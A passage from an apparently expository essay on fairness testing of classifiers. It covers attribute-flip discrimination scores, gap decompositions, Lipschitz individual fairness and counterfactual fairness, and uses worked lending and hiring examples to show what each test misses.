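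The two scores together show that the modification brought the totals for men and women close together, though gender still decided the output for 11.27% of inputs, or about one in nine. For some of these inputs only the male version gets the favourable output, and for the rest only the female version does. The two shares differ by 0.52 percentage points, so one is about 5.9% of all inputs and the other about 5.4%. They nearly cancel out in the totals, so the tree would have passed a test that compared only those.

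*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives an example that uses real-looking records instead of invented ones. Two women each have a male counterpart with identical features. The decisions favor the woman in one pair and the man in the other, so the proportion of favorable decisions is the same for women and men. The paper recommends the measure for decisions where many people share exactly the same features. That condition matters when testers have to find matching pairs in existing records, but Themis doesn't need it because it creates the matching person.

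Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that generated applicants can be unrealistic. Features such as age and education tend to go together, so changing one alone can produce someone unlike any real applicant. The 11.27% is also a share of possible inputs, all counted equally, rather than a share of people. An 18-year-old widow with a doctorate counts as much as a far more common kind of applicant, so the score for actual applicants could be higher or lower.

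### How later tools search for failures

Testing random inputs is an inefficient way to find rare discriminatory instances. The datasets used in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different inputs. Most newer tools therefore search in two stages, as *Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (2022) describes. A global search looks across all possible inputs to find a few discriminatory instances. A local search then makes small changes to features of those instances other than the protected attribute, on the assumption that similar inputs are often discriminatory too.

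The tools differ mainly in how they guide the search. Aequitas, the earliest of the two-stage tools, begins with random inputs. ADF works on neural networks and uses the gradient to move inputs towards the boundary between the two decisions, where changing one attribute is more likely to flip the decision. *Latent Imitator* (2023) is designed to find inputs that resemble the original data. All of them search where failures are likely, so the number they find reflects the search more than how common failures are.

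*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025), by a group led by Akash, takes a different approach, starting from the observation that "testing can show the presence of discrimination, but never its absence". Its tool, HyFair, translates a neural network into a system of equations and inequalities. A solver then either finds two inputs that differ only in protected attributes but get different outputs, or proves that no such pair exists. If it finds a pair, HyFair searches nearby for people who get as many different outputs as possible when their protected attributes are changed. On one network trained on the Adult data, the solver found 18.6 failing pairs on average, compared with 0.6 for an earlier verification tool.

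*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026), one of the newest tools, runs inside a programmer's code editor. It trains a neural network on the programmer's dataset and searches it for discriminatory instances, first by following the gradient and then by adding random noise to the other features. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari report that all 200 people they analysed from the German credit data were discriminatory instances, but this figure is hard to interpret. For each person, the tool averages the predicted probabilities over all versions of the sensitive attributes and reports discrimination if the uncertainty of that average is above 0.1 bits. It would therefore flag anyone about whom the network was only 90% sure, even if the network ignored age and sex entirely. In the same evaluation, the lowest predicted probability among a person's versions was on average 94% of the highest, so changing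 age and sex seems to have made little difference for most people.

Du and Chen loosen the definition of a failure by allowing two inputs to differ in both the sensitive attribute and the feature it influences most. Under this definition, existing tools found more failures in 1,209 of 1,296 experiments, although some increase is expected when pairs may differ in more ways. Changing a second feature is a step towards the causal notions of fairness in the next section.

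For the credit-record classifier, a better search would not help a test that changes only the group, because there is no discriminatory instance to find. A solver like HyFair's would prove that none exists.

### Proof that a group-blind classifier passes

The causal discrimination score of a classifier f is

score(f) = share of inputs (x, a) for which f(x, a′) ≠ f(x, a) for at least one other group a′

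If f is group-blind, then f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x and every pair of groups a and a′. No input can meet the condition, so the score is exactly zero.

The proof uses no other fact about the classifier, so the score is zero regardless of what f does with the other features, how often it is right, or whether the minority supplied half of the training records or none. The score is also zero for any choice of test inputs, including random inputs, real applicants and inputs that a search selected to be as difficult as possible.

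Conversely, if the score is zero on every possible input, then all groups get the same output at each x, so the classifier is group-blind by definition. An exhaustive attribute-flip test therefore tests only whether the classifier is group-blind. If a developer has left the sensitive attribute out of a program's inputs, the score will always be zero, because the test changes a field that the program never reads.

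The credit example has only four possible inputs:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Formal record (x = 1) | Approve | Approve |
| No formal record (x = 0) | Refuse | Refuse |

Changing an applicant's group moves them across a row of this table, and the decision stays the same in both rows. The minority does badly because far more of its members are in the bottom row, and the test never moves anyone between rows.

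### Splitting a gap into two parts

A short piece of algebra shows how much of a selection-rate gap an attribute-flip test leaves out. Let a be the majority and b the minority, and write E_a for an average over the members of group a. Since f is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, E_a[f(x, a)] is the share of the majority that the classifier approves. Now consider E_a[f(x, b)], the share of the majority that it would approve if their files said "minority" and were otherwise unchanged. Subtracting this number and adding it back gives

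E_a[f(x, a)] − E_b[f(x, b)] = E_a[f(x, a) − f(x, b)] + ( E_a[f(x, b)] − E_b[f(x, b)] )

The left side is the selection-rate gap. On the right, the *flip term*, E_a[f(x, a) − f(x, b)], is the average change in the decision when the tester alters only the group. The *feature term*, in the large brackets, compares the features of the two groups' members with the group entry fixed at b.

For the credit-record classifier, the flip term is zero. The feature term is the difference between the groups in the share of people with a formal record, 60% − 20% = 40 percentage points, so the test leaves out the whole gap.

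A causal discrimination score of zero on real applicants guarantees that the flip term is zero. The reverse isn't true, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the flip term but not in the score, as they did in the decision tree with 0.52% and 11.27%. The test can therefore detect changes that cancel out in the group gap, but it doesn't measure the feature term.

The feature term is limited only by how much the groups' features differ. It can't exceed the total variation distance, introduced in the previous section, between the two groups' feature distributions. If the groups have nearly the same features, a group-blind classifier must have nearly equal selection rates. In the credit example, the distance is 0.4 and the gap is also 0.4, the maximum possible.

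Economists have used this kind of split since the 1970s to study differences in average outcomes, such as the wages of men and women. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) calls it the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. An economist has to estimate what women would earn if employers paid them as they pay men, whereas someone testing a computer program can change the attribute in the input and run the program.

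Economists' traditional names for the two parts are misleading here. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar et al., 2026) follows the usual practice of calling the part that comes from different features "explained" and the rest "unexplained". In the credit example, the entire gap between the groups counts as "explained" by formal records, even though the classifier is wrong to rely on those records to judge people for whom they are not very informative.

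Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari may have found a large feature term in real data. In their network for the Adult dataset, race had almost no direct influence on the predictions, with an average importance of 0.010 compared with 0.891 for years of education. Yet the selection rate of one racial group was only 56.4% of the other's, which they attribute to features correlated with race. An average importance can hide a strong effect on a small group, so these figures don't prove that a flip test would have found nothing, but they are consistent with a large feature term. According to the survey of fairness testing, the main disadvantage of the attribute-flip definition is that it ignores such relationships between the sensitive attribute and the other features.

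The same algebra works for error rates, with each decision scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The flip term for a group-blind classifier is again zero, so in the credit example it leaves out the entire 44-point gap between the majority's error rate of 14% and the minority's 58%. The groups differ both in how many people have a record and in how many of those without one would repay. If the minority had records as often as the majority but still repaid at its own rates, its error rate would be 34%, which attributes 20 of the 44 points to repayment and 24 to missing records. The split changes if the records are changed first. A group with the minority's records and the majority's repayment rates would have an error rate of 18%, which attributes 40 points to repayment and 4 to records. On either calculation, a large part of the gap depends on who repays, and comparing two outputs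 cannot show that.

### When the group score exceeds the causal score

Galhotra and colleagues prove that a program's group score can never exceed its causal discrimination score for the same attributes (Theorem 4.3), which seems to contradict the account above. Angell and colleagues repeat the theorem, and Themis uses it to skip tests. If it were true of real applicants, a perfect result on an attribute-flip test would guarantee equal selection rates.

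The theorem is correct for the inputs that Galhotra and colleagues had in mind. Suppose there are N possible combinations x of the other features, that each can occur with every group, and that all inputs count equally. Let a be the group with the highest selection rate and b the one with the lowest. Then

group score = (1/N) × Σ f(x, a) − (1/N) × Σ f(x, b)

= (1/N) × Σ [ f(x, a) − f(x, b) ]

≤ (1/N) × Σ | f(x, a) − f(x, b) |

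where each sum runs over all N combinations. The last line is the share of combinations at which groups a and b get different outputs. Every input with such a combination is a discriminatory instance, whatever its group, so this share can't exceed the causal discrimination score. That completes the proof.

The step from the first line to the second fails on real populations. It pairs each x in group a with the same x in group b, which is possible only if both averages give that x the same weight. Counting all inputs equally ensures this. A somewhat weaker condition would also be enough: the features have the same distribution in every group. The theorem holds when the feature term in the earlier split is zero.

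Real groups seldom meet that condition. Among the lender's applicants, 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority have a formal record, so the group score is 40% and the causal discrimination score is 0%. The condition is implicit in Galhotra and colleagues' definitions, which compute both scores over all possible inputs. Their proof doesn't mention it and goes directly from a difference in frequencies to inputs whose output changes with the group. A reader who remembers only the theorem could easily misapply it to a bank's customers.

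The paper's own measurements include seven cases in which the group score is higher than the causal score. For example, a logistic regression adjusted to be fair by race scored 8.90% for gender on the group measure and 7.20% on the causal one. These cases don't refute the theorem, because Themis estimates both scores from random samples and can overestimate the group score or underestimate the causal one.

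With its default settings, Themis's group score also misses the credit-record classifier's 40-point gap. Themis computes the score by fixing the group and filling in the other fields at random, with equal chances for each value. Half of the invented applicants in each group therefore have a formal record, so the classifier approves 50% of both groups and the score is zero. The gap appears only when applicants' features are distributed as they are in the real population.

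Galhotra and colleagues were aware of this. They describe a loan program that considers only income and savings. If older people have more of both on average, the program gives loans to a larger share of them even though it ignores age. They call any score, group or causal, *apparent discrimination* when a tester measures it on a restricted set of inputs, such as those typical of a bank's customers, and they say it is important to measure. Their real example is the software Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery. It didn't consider race, but it left out many neighbourhoods where minorities lived because other inputs were correlated with race.

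They also write that Themis could have detected the problem before Amazon released the software. This is plausible only for the group score, and only if someone had given Themis realistic inputs. A program that doesn't use race has a causal discrimination score of zero on any set of inputs. Users can give Themis test inputs or a description of how real inputs are distributed, but Galhotra and colleagues didn't evaluate this option in their experiments. With real applicants as inputs, the group score would show the lender's 40-point gap. It would show the same gap if the minority members without a record were bad risks whom the classifier was right to refuse, because the group score doesn't use the true outcome either.

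### A more accurate rule that fails

A rule that serves the minority much better can also fail the test, such as the rule from the previous section that approves every minority applicant but only those majority applicants with a formal record. The table compares this rule with the group-blind rule. Figures that depend on the mix of groups are based on the training sample of 9,500 majority and 500 minority cases.

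| | Record only (group-blind) | Group-specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, majority | 14% | 14% |
| Wrong decisions, minority | 58% | 26% |
| Wrong decisions, whole sample | 16.2% | 14.6% |
| Approved, majority | 60% | 60% |
| Approved, minority | 20% | 100% |
| Discriminatory instances, whole sample | 0% | 42% |
| Causal discrimination score, all inputs equal | 0% | 50% |

Under the group-specific rule, changing a person's group reverses the decision for everyone without a record. That is 3,800 majority members and 400 minority members, or 42% of the sample. The share is 50% on Themis's uniform inputs, because half of those inputs have no record.

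The test is working properly, since someone can reasonably object to this kind of unequal treatment whatever the error rates are. The 760 majority members who had no record and would have repaid have a particularly good complaint, because the lender would have approved them if they had belonged to the minority. But the score misleads a developer who uses it to decide which of two classifiers does less harm, because minimising it would mean choosing the rule that misclassifies 58% of the minority.

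The choice of reference group matters for this rule, although it made no difference to the selection-rate gap of the group-blind classifier. The selection-rate gap is now 60% − 100%, or −40 points. Changing the majority's files to "minority" gives a flip term of −40 points and a feature term of zero. Changing the minority's files to "majority" instead gives a flip term of −80 points and a feature term of +40. Both calculations are correct, but the first suggests that the groups' different features play no part in the gap, while the second suggests that they play a large one.

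Quintero and colleagues found such conflicts in real data when they compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one dataset. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets. With the most complex of their five models, it did so in 76 subsets, though only 19 of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) averages the two calculations into a single answer, which for the lender's rule gives a flip term of −60 points and a feature term of +20. Quintero and colleagues object that averaging hides such disagreements, and they recommend reporting both versions.

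In some populations, a group-blind lending rule passes every attribute-flip test but leaves both groups and the bank worse off than a rule that considers group. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) describes a bank whose applicants' features predict repayment differently in the two groups. Averaged over both groups, the chance of repayment is 50% whatever the features are. In the example, the bank profits only if the chance of repayment is above a threshold that lies between one half and two thirds. If the bank may consider group, it can identify applicants who are good risks and lend to them. If it may not, every applicant appears to have a 50% chance of repaying, so nobody gets a loan.

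Tools that repair programs based on these tests can therefore remove a useful distinction. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash and colleagues learn rules that describe where a program's decisions depend on the sensitive attribute, then use them as "guardrails" that block or change those decisions. The guardrails reduced the number of discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2 in the hiring program from the first section, and removed between 40% and 70% of such instances in neural networks. A guardrail on the lender's group-specific rule would cover everyone without a formal record. Refusing them all would return the minority's error rate to 58%, while approving them all would raise the majority's from 14% to 38%. Akash and colleagues also allow a guardrail to pass cases to a human reviewer, but here the reviewer would receive 42% of all applications and would need information other than x to do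 any better.

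## Whether stronger notions of individual fairness close the gap

The attribute-flip test detects no problem in the credit-record classifier because the lender would refuse the same minority applicants if their files listed them as majority. Stronger notions of individual fairness compare applicants differently. A similarity metric compares applicants who are alike in what matters for the loan, even if their files look different. Counterfactual fairness compares an applicant with the person they would have been in the other group. Counterfactual situation testing examines how the lender treats real people who resemble that imagined person.

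### Treating similar people similarly

The general form of individual fairness, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), is a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how fast the chance of approval may change as people become less alike. Dwork and colleagues' *Fairness Through Awareness* has the lender look for the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that meet this condition.

To see what the condition adds to the attribute flip, suppose someone knew each applicant's true chance of repaying and set d to twice the difference between two applicants' chances. With this choice of scale, two people may get opposite decisions only if their chances are at least 50 percentage points apart.

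| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Record-only rule | Group-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, formal record | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| Majority, no record | 20% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minority, formal record | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| Minority, no record | 70% | Refuse | Approve |

The record-only rule now fails because it approves minority applicants with a record and refuses those without one, although the distance between them is only 0.4. The group-specific rule passes because the closest people it treats differently are applicants without a record from the two groups, who are exactly 1 apart. Both results are the reverse of those from the attribute-flip test.

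The result depends on where the metric comes from. A lender might instead use its unbalanced sample to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, without looking at groups. The estimates would be 90% for people with a record and about 25% for everyone else, so the distance between the two kinds of applicant would be 1.3. The record-only rule passes under this metric, but the group-specific rule fails because it treats two people at distance zero differently. A metric learned from the same sample as the classifier can therefore have the same error.

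### How large a gap the condition allows

Dwork and colleagues also prove how far apart two groups' selection rates can be when a rule meets the Lipschitz condition. The limit is the *earthmover distance* between the groups. Imagine each group's distribution of features as a pile of earth. The earthmover distance is the lowest cost of reshaping one pile into the other, if moving a unit of earth from x to y costs d(x, y). In symbols,

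|selection rate of S − selection rate of T| ≤ d_EM(S, T)

Any pairing of members of S with members of T that uses up both groups (splitting people into fractions if necessary) limits the gap in selection rates. The gap is the average difference in approval chances within the pairs, and under the condition, no pair's difference can exceed the distance between its members. So the gap can't exceed the average distance, and the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit. If no distance is greater than 1, some rule that meets the condition reaches this limit exactly.

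In the credit example, 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority have a formal record. Suppose the metric depends only on records and puts people with and without one at distance t. Making the two distributions match means moving 40% of one group across that distance, so selection rates can differ by at most 0.4t. That limit is 4 percentage points if t is 0.1. If t is 1, it is 40 points, which is the record-only rule's actual gap.

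So the guarantee is weakest where the groups differ most. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a minority that makes up a tenth of the population and a metric that divides everyone into two distant clusters, roughly by credit score. The low-score cluster contains nine tenths of the minority and an equal number of majority members, who make up a tenth of the majority. A bank could show its better loan offer only to the high-score cluster, reaching 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority, without breaking the condition. Dwork and colleagues add that a hostile bank could instead show the low-score cluster an offensive advertisement, which would drive away most of the minority and keep most of the majority's business.

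In this example, forcing the selection rates to match would leave the bank little ability to distinguish good risks from bad. Minority members would have to see the better offer as often as majority members do, and the Lipschitz condition would then extend that treatment to the majority members in the same cluster. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest requiring equal selection rates and applying the Lipschitz condition strictly only within each group. Xu and Strohmer (2024) prove a more general conflict in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*. They adjust a trained model's predictions to give every group the same distribution of outcomes with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Under mild assumptions, this adjustment breaks the Lipschitz condition unless the groups' distributions already matched, because it changes the same original prediction differently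 depending on the person's group. A looser condition, which only limits how differently the model may treat people within a certain distance of each other, can sometimes still hold after the adjustment.

### Unfair rules that pass, and the problem of choosing a metric

The condition also allows some rules that seem plainly discriminatory. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, starts with a model that scores people, for example on how well they suit a job, and assumes these scores are fair. He then changes the scores in ways that never increase the difference between any two people's scores. If the original scores met the Lipschitz condition, the new ones must too.

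The simplest change is to subtract the same number from everybody's score. If one group is concentrated just above the pass mark, most of the people who now fail will come from that group. A lender can do the same thing unintentionally by raising its cut-off to suit the majority's records. Räz's more elaborate change is a "fold". Suppose the pass mark is 55 and the fold runs from 60 to 70. Scores up to 60 stay as they are. Scores from 60 to 70 are reflected around 60, so 62 becomes 58 and 69 becomes 51. Everyone above 70 loses 20 points. People who originally scored between 65 and 75 now fail, while weaker candidates who scored between 55 and 65 still pass. A group concentrated between 65 and 75 would lose most of its places to less suitable people.

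Räz points out that these constructions target a group only if the groups are unevenly spread over the scores. They also depend on applying the condition to scores rather than final decisions. A cut-off can give opposite decisions to people who score 54 and 56, which a Lipschitz condition on the decisions themselves would normally forbid. But many systems produce only a score, and someone else sets the cut-off.

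Räz's other objection is that detailed features can weaken the condition. If a file identifies each person uniquely, and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1, every possible rule meets the condition. He shows that a more sensible metric doesn't fully solve this. If people count as alike only when they have exactly the same chance of repaying, there may be very few such pairs in detailed files, so the condition restricts very little.

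Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that there is no principled way to choose the similarity metric. One option is to have a second algorithm identify which features predict the outcome, but someone then has to check whether that algorithm is fair. Checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on. Equally accurate algorithms may also rely on different features and so produce different metrics. Another option is to ask people to judge who is similar, but their judgments may contain the prejudices that the test is supposed to detect. Eva takes this last objection from Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, which argues that treating similar people similarly can't serve as a definition of fairness.

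Eva prefers *base rate tracking*, which compares groups. It requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates, the shares of their members who have the outcome. This test detects the discrimination in the credit example. Scores estimated from the unbalanced sample average 64% for the majority and 38% for the minority, so the majority scores 26 points higher. But its true repayment rate is 12 points lower, at 62% compared with 74% for the minority.

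Unlike the attribute flip, base rate tracking needs true outcomes. It also misses errors that cancel out within a group. If a lender swapped the scores of its best and worst minority applicants, the group's average would stay the same. Eva would catch this by adding other group measures, such as equal error rates. But Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that no algorithm can satisfy both base rate tracking and *equalised odds* outside trivial cases. Equalised odds requires groups to have equal error rates, both among people who have the outcome and among those who don't. A tester can treat failure on either measure as a warning sign, but can't reasonably demand that a lender pass both.

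### Asking what would have happened in the other group

Counterfactual fairness replaces the metric with a causal model. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, describe a model made up of hidden background factors U and equations that say how these factors and the sensitive attribute A produce everything in a person's file. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant with features x and group a, every possible decision y and every other group a′,

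P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means that the model sets the applicant's group to a′ and recalculates whatever depends on it. Unlike an attribute flip, this also changes any other parts of the applicant's file that group affects in the model.

A group-blind rule can therefore fail. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. Members of one race like red cars more than other people do but don't drive more aggressively. An insurer that charges more for red cars without looking at race overcharges members of that race. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can fix this by including race in its calculation, which lets it work out how much a red car reveals about someone's driving, but the corrected rule would fail an attribute-flip test.

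Whether the credit-record classifier fails depends on why minority applicants lack records. Suppose group membership is the cause, because banks make it harder for the minority to borrow. Give each applicant a hidden number U, spread evenly between 0 and 100, for how difficult they would find it to get a bank loan. Majority members have a record if U is below 60, and minority members if it is below 20. For a minority applicant without a record, the calculation has three steps:

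1. Use the file to narrow down U, which must lie between 20 and 100.
2. Change the applicant's group to the majority.
3. Recalculate the record. The applicant would have one if U is below 60, which is half of the remaining range.

The applicant has no chance of a loan but would have had a 50% chance as a member of the majority, so the classifier is counterfactually unfair. 40% of the minority would have got a different decision had they belonged to the majority.

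Suppose instead that group and records are only correlated. Perhaps the region where a family lived two generations ago influenced both which group its descendants belong to and whether they use banks. Changing only the group then leaves the record unchanged, so the classifier passes despite the same 40-point gap in selection rates. Kusner and colleagues would probably object to the choice of sensitive attribute, because they say testers should normally treat the causes of a sensitive attribute as sensitive too. If testers treated the family's region as sensitive, the classifier would fail again, but someone has to know that the region matters.

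A failure isn't evidence that the decisions are wrong, because the definition is agnostic about how good a predictor is, as Kusner and colleagues note. If only 20% of minority members without a record would repay, the classifier would fail in the same way. The group-specific rule makes far fewer mistakes about the minority than the record-only rule, but it does no better on this test. It approves every minority applicant, but the lender would have refused 40% of them as majority members because they would have had no record. Approving everyone passes, although it makes far more mistakes about the majority than either rule.

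Kusner and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. Under a causal model in which race and sex affect all of these scores, a predictor that left out race and sex was still counterfactually unfair with respect to race. Two predictors built to be counterfactually fair had somewhat larger errors than that predictor (0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.894). The fairness check used data simulated from the causal model, so it assumes the model is right and provides no evidence for it.

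Kusner and colleagues concede that data often can't settle this, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. In the credit example, having a record as a majority member might be independent of having one as a minority member. The shares with records would still be 60% and 20%, but 56% of the minority, rather than 40%, would have got a different decision. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, raise a more basic difficulty, which is that the question itself is unclear. They imagine a Black defendant, Bob, and ask which White Bob is the right comparison. White Bob might have White parents but live in the same neighbourhood, or his family might have been White for generations and live somewhere else.

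### Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to equal selection rates

Rosenblatt and Witter (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is nearly the same as equal selection rates. They say that any counterfactually fair algorithm has equal selection rates, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal selection rates counterfactually fair. If the two were the same, a tester could skip the causal model and compare approval rates across groups. On several datasets, their two simple methods did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness.

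In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) rejects both halves of the equivalence as general claims. Silva, one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, accepts that it implies equal selection rates in the special case where the prediction uses only hidden factors that are independent of the group. It does not imply equal rates when the prediction uses features that come before the group in the causal order and are correlated with it. If the family's region explains both group and record, the credit-record classifier is an example, because it is counterfactually fair but has a 40-point gap.

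For the other direction, suppose a lender ranks applicants by income within each group and approves the top half of each, so selection rates are equal. If group membership shifts everyone's income but keeps people in the same order, a minority applicant who was approved would also have been approved if born into the majority. If a person's rank in one group is independent of the rank they would have had in the other, the chance of that is only 50%. Silva works through a version with normally distributed features, where the result depends on the correlation between a person's features in one group and the features they would have had in the other. Nobody can measure that correlation, because each person belongs to only one group.

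Silva traces the mistake to Rosenblatt and Witter's Theorem 4. By his account, the proof treats a quantity calculated from the predictions as if it were one of the real background causes of a person's features. His counterexamples are convincing. Equal selection rates can imply counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, and the conclusion depends mostly on those assumptions.

Anthis and Veitch work out which assumptions link counterfactual fairness to which group measure. They describe three ways in which a dataset can come to contain a misleading association between group and outcome:

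| Source of the association | Example | Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded outcome that depend on group | Police report and prosecute one race's crimes more often | Equal selection rates |
| Group and outcome both affect who is in the data | Richer patients and sicker patients get more lab tests | Equalised odds |
| Group and features both affect who is in the data | A bank's customers differ by group and finances | Calibration (a favourable prediction is right equally often in each group) |

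The middle row is encouraging because, in that setting, a counterfactually fair classifier must have equal error rates across groups for people who deserve the same decision. In tests on the Adult income data with a simulated sensitive attribute, the matching measure differed between groups by less than half a percentage point in every setting, while the other measures differed by as much as 82 points.

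But the equivalences hold only under restrictive conditions. Nothing must cause both the group and the other variables, and causal effects must not cancel out exactly. The association between group and outcome must also be "purely spurious", meaning that within each group, only features that the group doesn't affect help to predict the outcome. The credit example breaks this last condition if group membership causes missing records, because records still help to predict repayment within each group. A sample can also be unbalanced without matching the middle row. If a lender has few minority records because it had few minority customers, both among those who repaid and among those who didn't, there is no reason to expect counterfactual fairness to equalise its error rates.

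### Comparing people with their counterfactual's neighbours

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, keep the causal model but compare groups of real people instead of one person and one imagined copy. Their method extends situation testing, which finds people similar to a complainant in both groups and checks whether the protected group gets more refusals. If the complainant is a woman, their method looks for men whose attributes resemble those the causal model predicts she would have if she were a man, rather than her actual attributes.

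For each complainant, the method selects the k most similar people from her own group. It then uses the causal model to work out her counterfactual and selects the k people from the other group most similar to that counterfactual. It subtracts the second set's refusal rate from the first set's. A positive difference counts as possible discrimination, and a confidence interval indicates whether the difference could easily be due to chance.

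Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried this on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The bank's rule used only salary and account balance, but in the simulation being a woman lowered both. A woman earning $35,000, for example, would have earned $50,796 as a man. Their second test used the law school survey with an invented admissions rule that combined college grades and test scores and accepted about 2.3% of applicants. Neither rule used race or gender, so an attribute flip would have found no discrimination in either test. The table gives the number of people each method flagged with k set to 15, and their share of the protected group.

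| Method | Loans: women | Law school: non-white | Law school: women | Law school: non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Situation testing | 55 (3.2%) | 33 (0.9%) | 77 (0.8%) | 14 (0.8%) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (16.8%) | 256 (7.3%) | 78 (0.8%) | 130 (7.1%) |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 (22%) | 231 (6.6%) | 56 (0.6%) | 113 (6.2%) |
| Counterfactual situation testing, including the complainant and her counterfactual | 420 (24.5%) | 286 (8.2%) | 99 (1.0%) | 130 (7.1%) |

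Changing the comparator made a large difference for loans and for race, but almost none for women applying to law school. This is probably because sex had little effect on the scores, as Kusner and colleagues had found in the same survey. When Alvarez and Ruggieri tested race and gender separately and required both tests to be positive, they counted only 8 non-white women as victims of discrimination. They counted 130 when they treated "non-white woman" as a single category. European law recognises claims of combined race and gender discrimination only when discrimination is shown on each ground separately.

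All 376 loan cases that failed counterfactual fairness were among the 420 in the last row. In the other 44, the woman and her male counterfactual got the same decision, but people like her got more refusals than people like him. Such cases arise near the cut-off, where comparing a single pair can be misleading.

The confidence intervals call for some caution because the formula gives an interval of zero width when the bank refuses everybody in one set and approves everybody in the other. Themis's margin of error has the same flaw. The results also depend on k. With k at 250, the method flagged 534 women in the loan data instead of 288. When k is large enough that the two sets include everyone, the difference is the ordinary selection-rate gap.

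The method also can't show whether a refusal was a mistake. Alvarez and Ruggieri explain that they measured group fairness in their loan example only by selection rates because they had no true outcomes. A woman who was refused a loan might have defaulted even if their method flags her case, or repaid even if it doesn't.

### When the same feature means opposite things

All three notions can miss an error gap completely if the groups have the same features but those features mean different things in each group. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, families in a minority group steer their most talented students towards science and engineering and the less talented towards finance, while families in the rest of the population do the reverse. An employer that doesn't know this recruits from finance, and so hires the less talented members of the minority even if it hires equal shares of both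 groups. Dwork and colleagues use the example to criticise equal selection rates, but it is also a problem for tests of individual fairness.

Suppose half of each group studied finance and the other half engineering. In the majority, 90% of the finance graduates and 10% of the engineers would do well in the job. In the minority, these rates are reversed. If the minority supplies 5% of the past cases, 86% of the finance graduates in the sample did well, compared with 14% of the engineers, so the employer's classifier learns to hire finance graduates.

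| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 50% | 50% |
| Would do well | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions | 10% | 90% |

This is a milder version of the linear classifier that was wrong about the whole minority, and it passes nearly everything:

- **Attribute flip:** the classifier is group-blind, so the score is zero.
- **Similarity metric:** if the metric looks only at the field of study and puts the two fields at distance 1, the classifier meets the Lipschitz condition. The earthmover distance between the groups is zero, which is the strongest possible guarantee of equal selection rates, but the error-rate gap is 80 points.
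- **Counterfactual fairness:** equal shares of both groups study finance, so a modeller could easily assume that group has no effect on the choice of field. The classifier then passes.
- **Counterfactual situation testing:** under the same causal model, minority engineers' counterfactuals are majority engineers. The employer rejects both, so the difference is zero.

Even base rate tracking finds no problem, since the average scores and the base rates are 50% in both groups.

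A better causal model would catch the error by treating talent as a background factor that leads people to different fields in different groups. In that model, a talented minority engineer would have studied finance if she had belonged to the majority, and the employer would have hired her. But the data on groups and fields fit both models equally well. A modeller would choose the better one only after learning, from outcomes or from knowledge of the culture, that talented people in the two groups choose different fields.

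Imagine a second population with the same groups, fields of study and classifier, but where finance graduates are the better hires in both groups. The error rate is then 10% in each group. Any test that uses only the features, the groups, the decisions, and a metric or causal model chosen without reference to outcomes has the same inputs in both populations, so it must return the same result. Yet the error-rate gap is 80 points in the first population and zero in the second. To distinguish the two, a test needs information about true outcomes.

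The similarity metric in this example was a bad one, and a better metric would reveal the discrimination. On the true metric that Dwork and colleagues had in mind, a minority engineer and a majority finance graduate are at distance zero, because each has a 90% chance of doing well. The employer hires one and rejects the other, so the classifier violates individual fairness. What the attribute flip misses is therefore not a good reason to dismiss individual fairness as a whole.

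Such a metric is hard to build because someone has to know P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a), the chance of a good outcome for each combination of features in each group. With a single feature this is easy. Among 10,000 past cases there would be about 250 minority engineers, and their outcomes would reveal the mistake. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million combinations, and 500 minority records can cover very few of them. A model would have to estimate the rest, and one trained on the same unbalanced sample could easily repeat the classifier's error. People who know both cultures could supply some of the missing knowledge, as Dwork and colleagues hoped when they suggested that regulators or civil rights organisations might propose metrics. New outcomes won't supply the rest, because the employer never sees how the people it rejects would have done. Counting errors by group also requires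 true outcomes, but only enough to estimate an average for each group.

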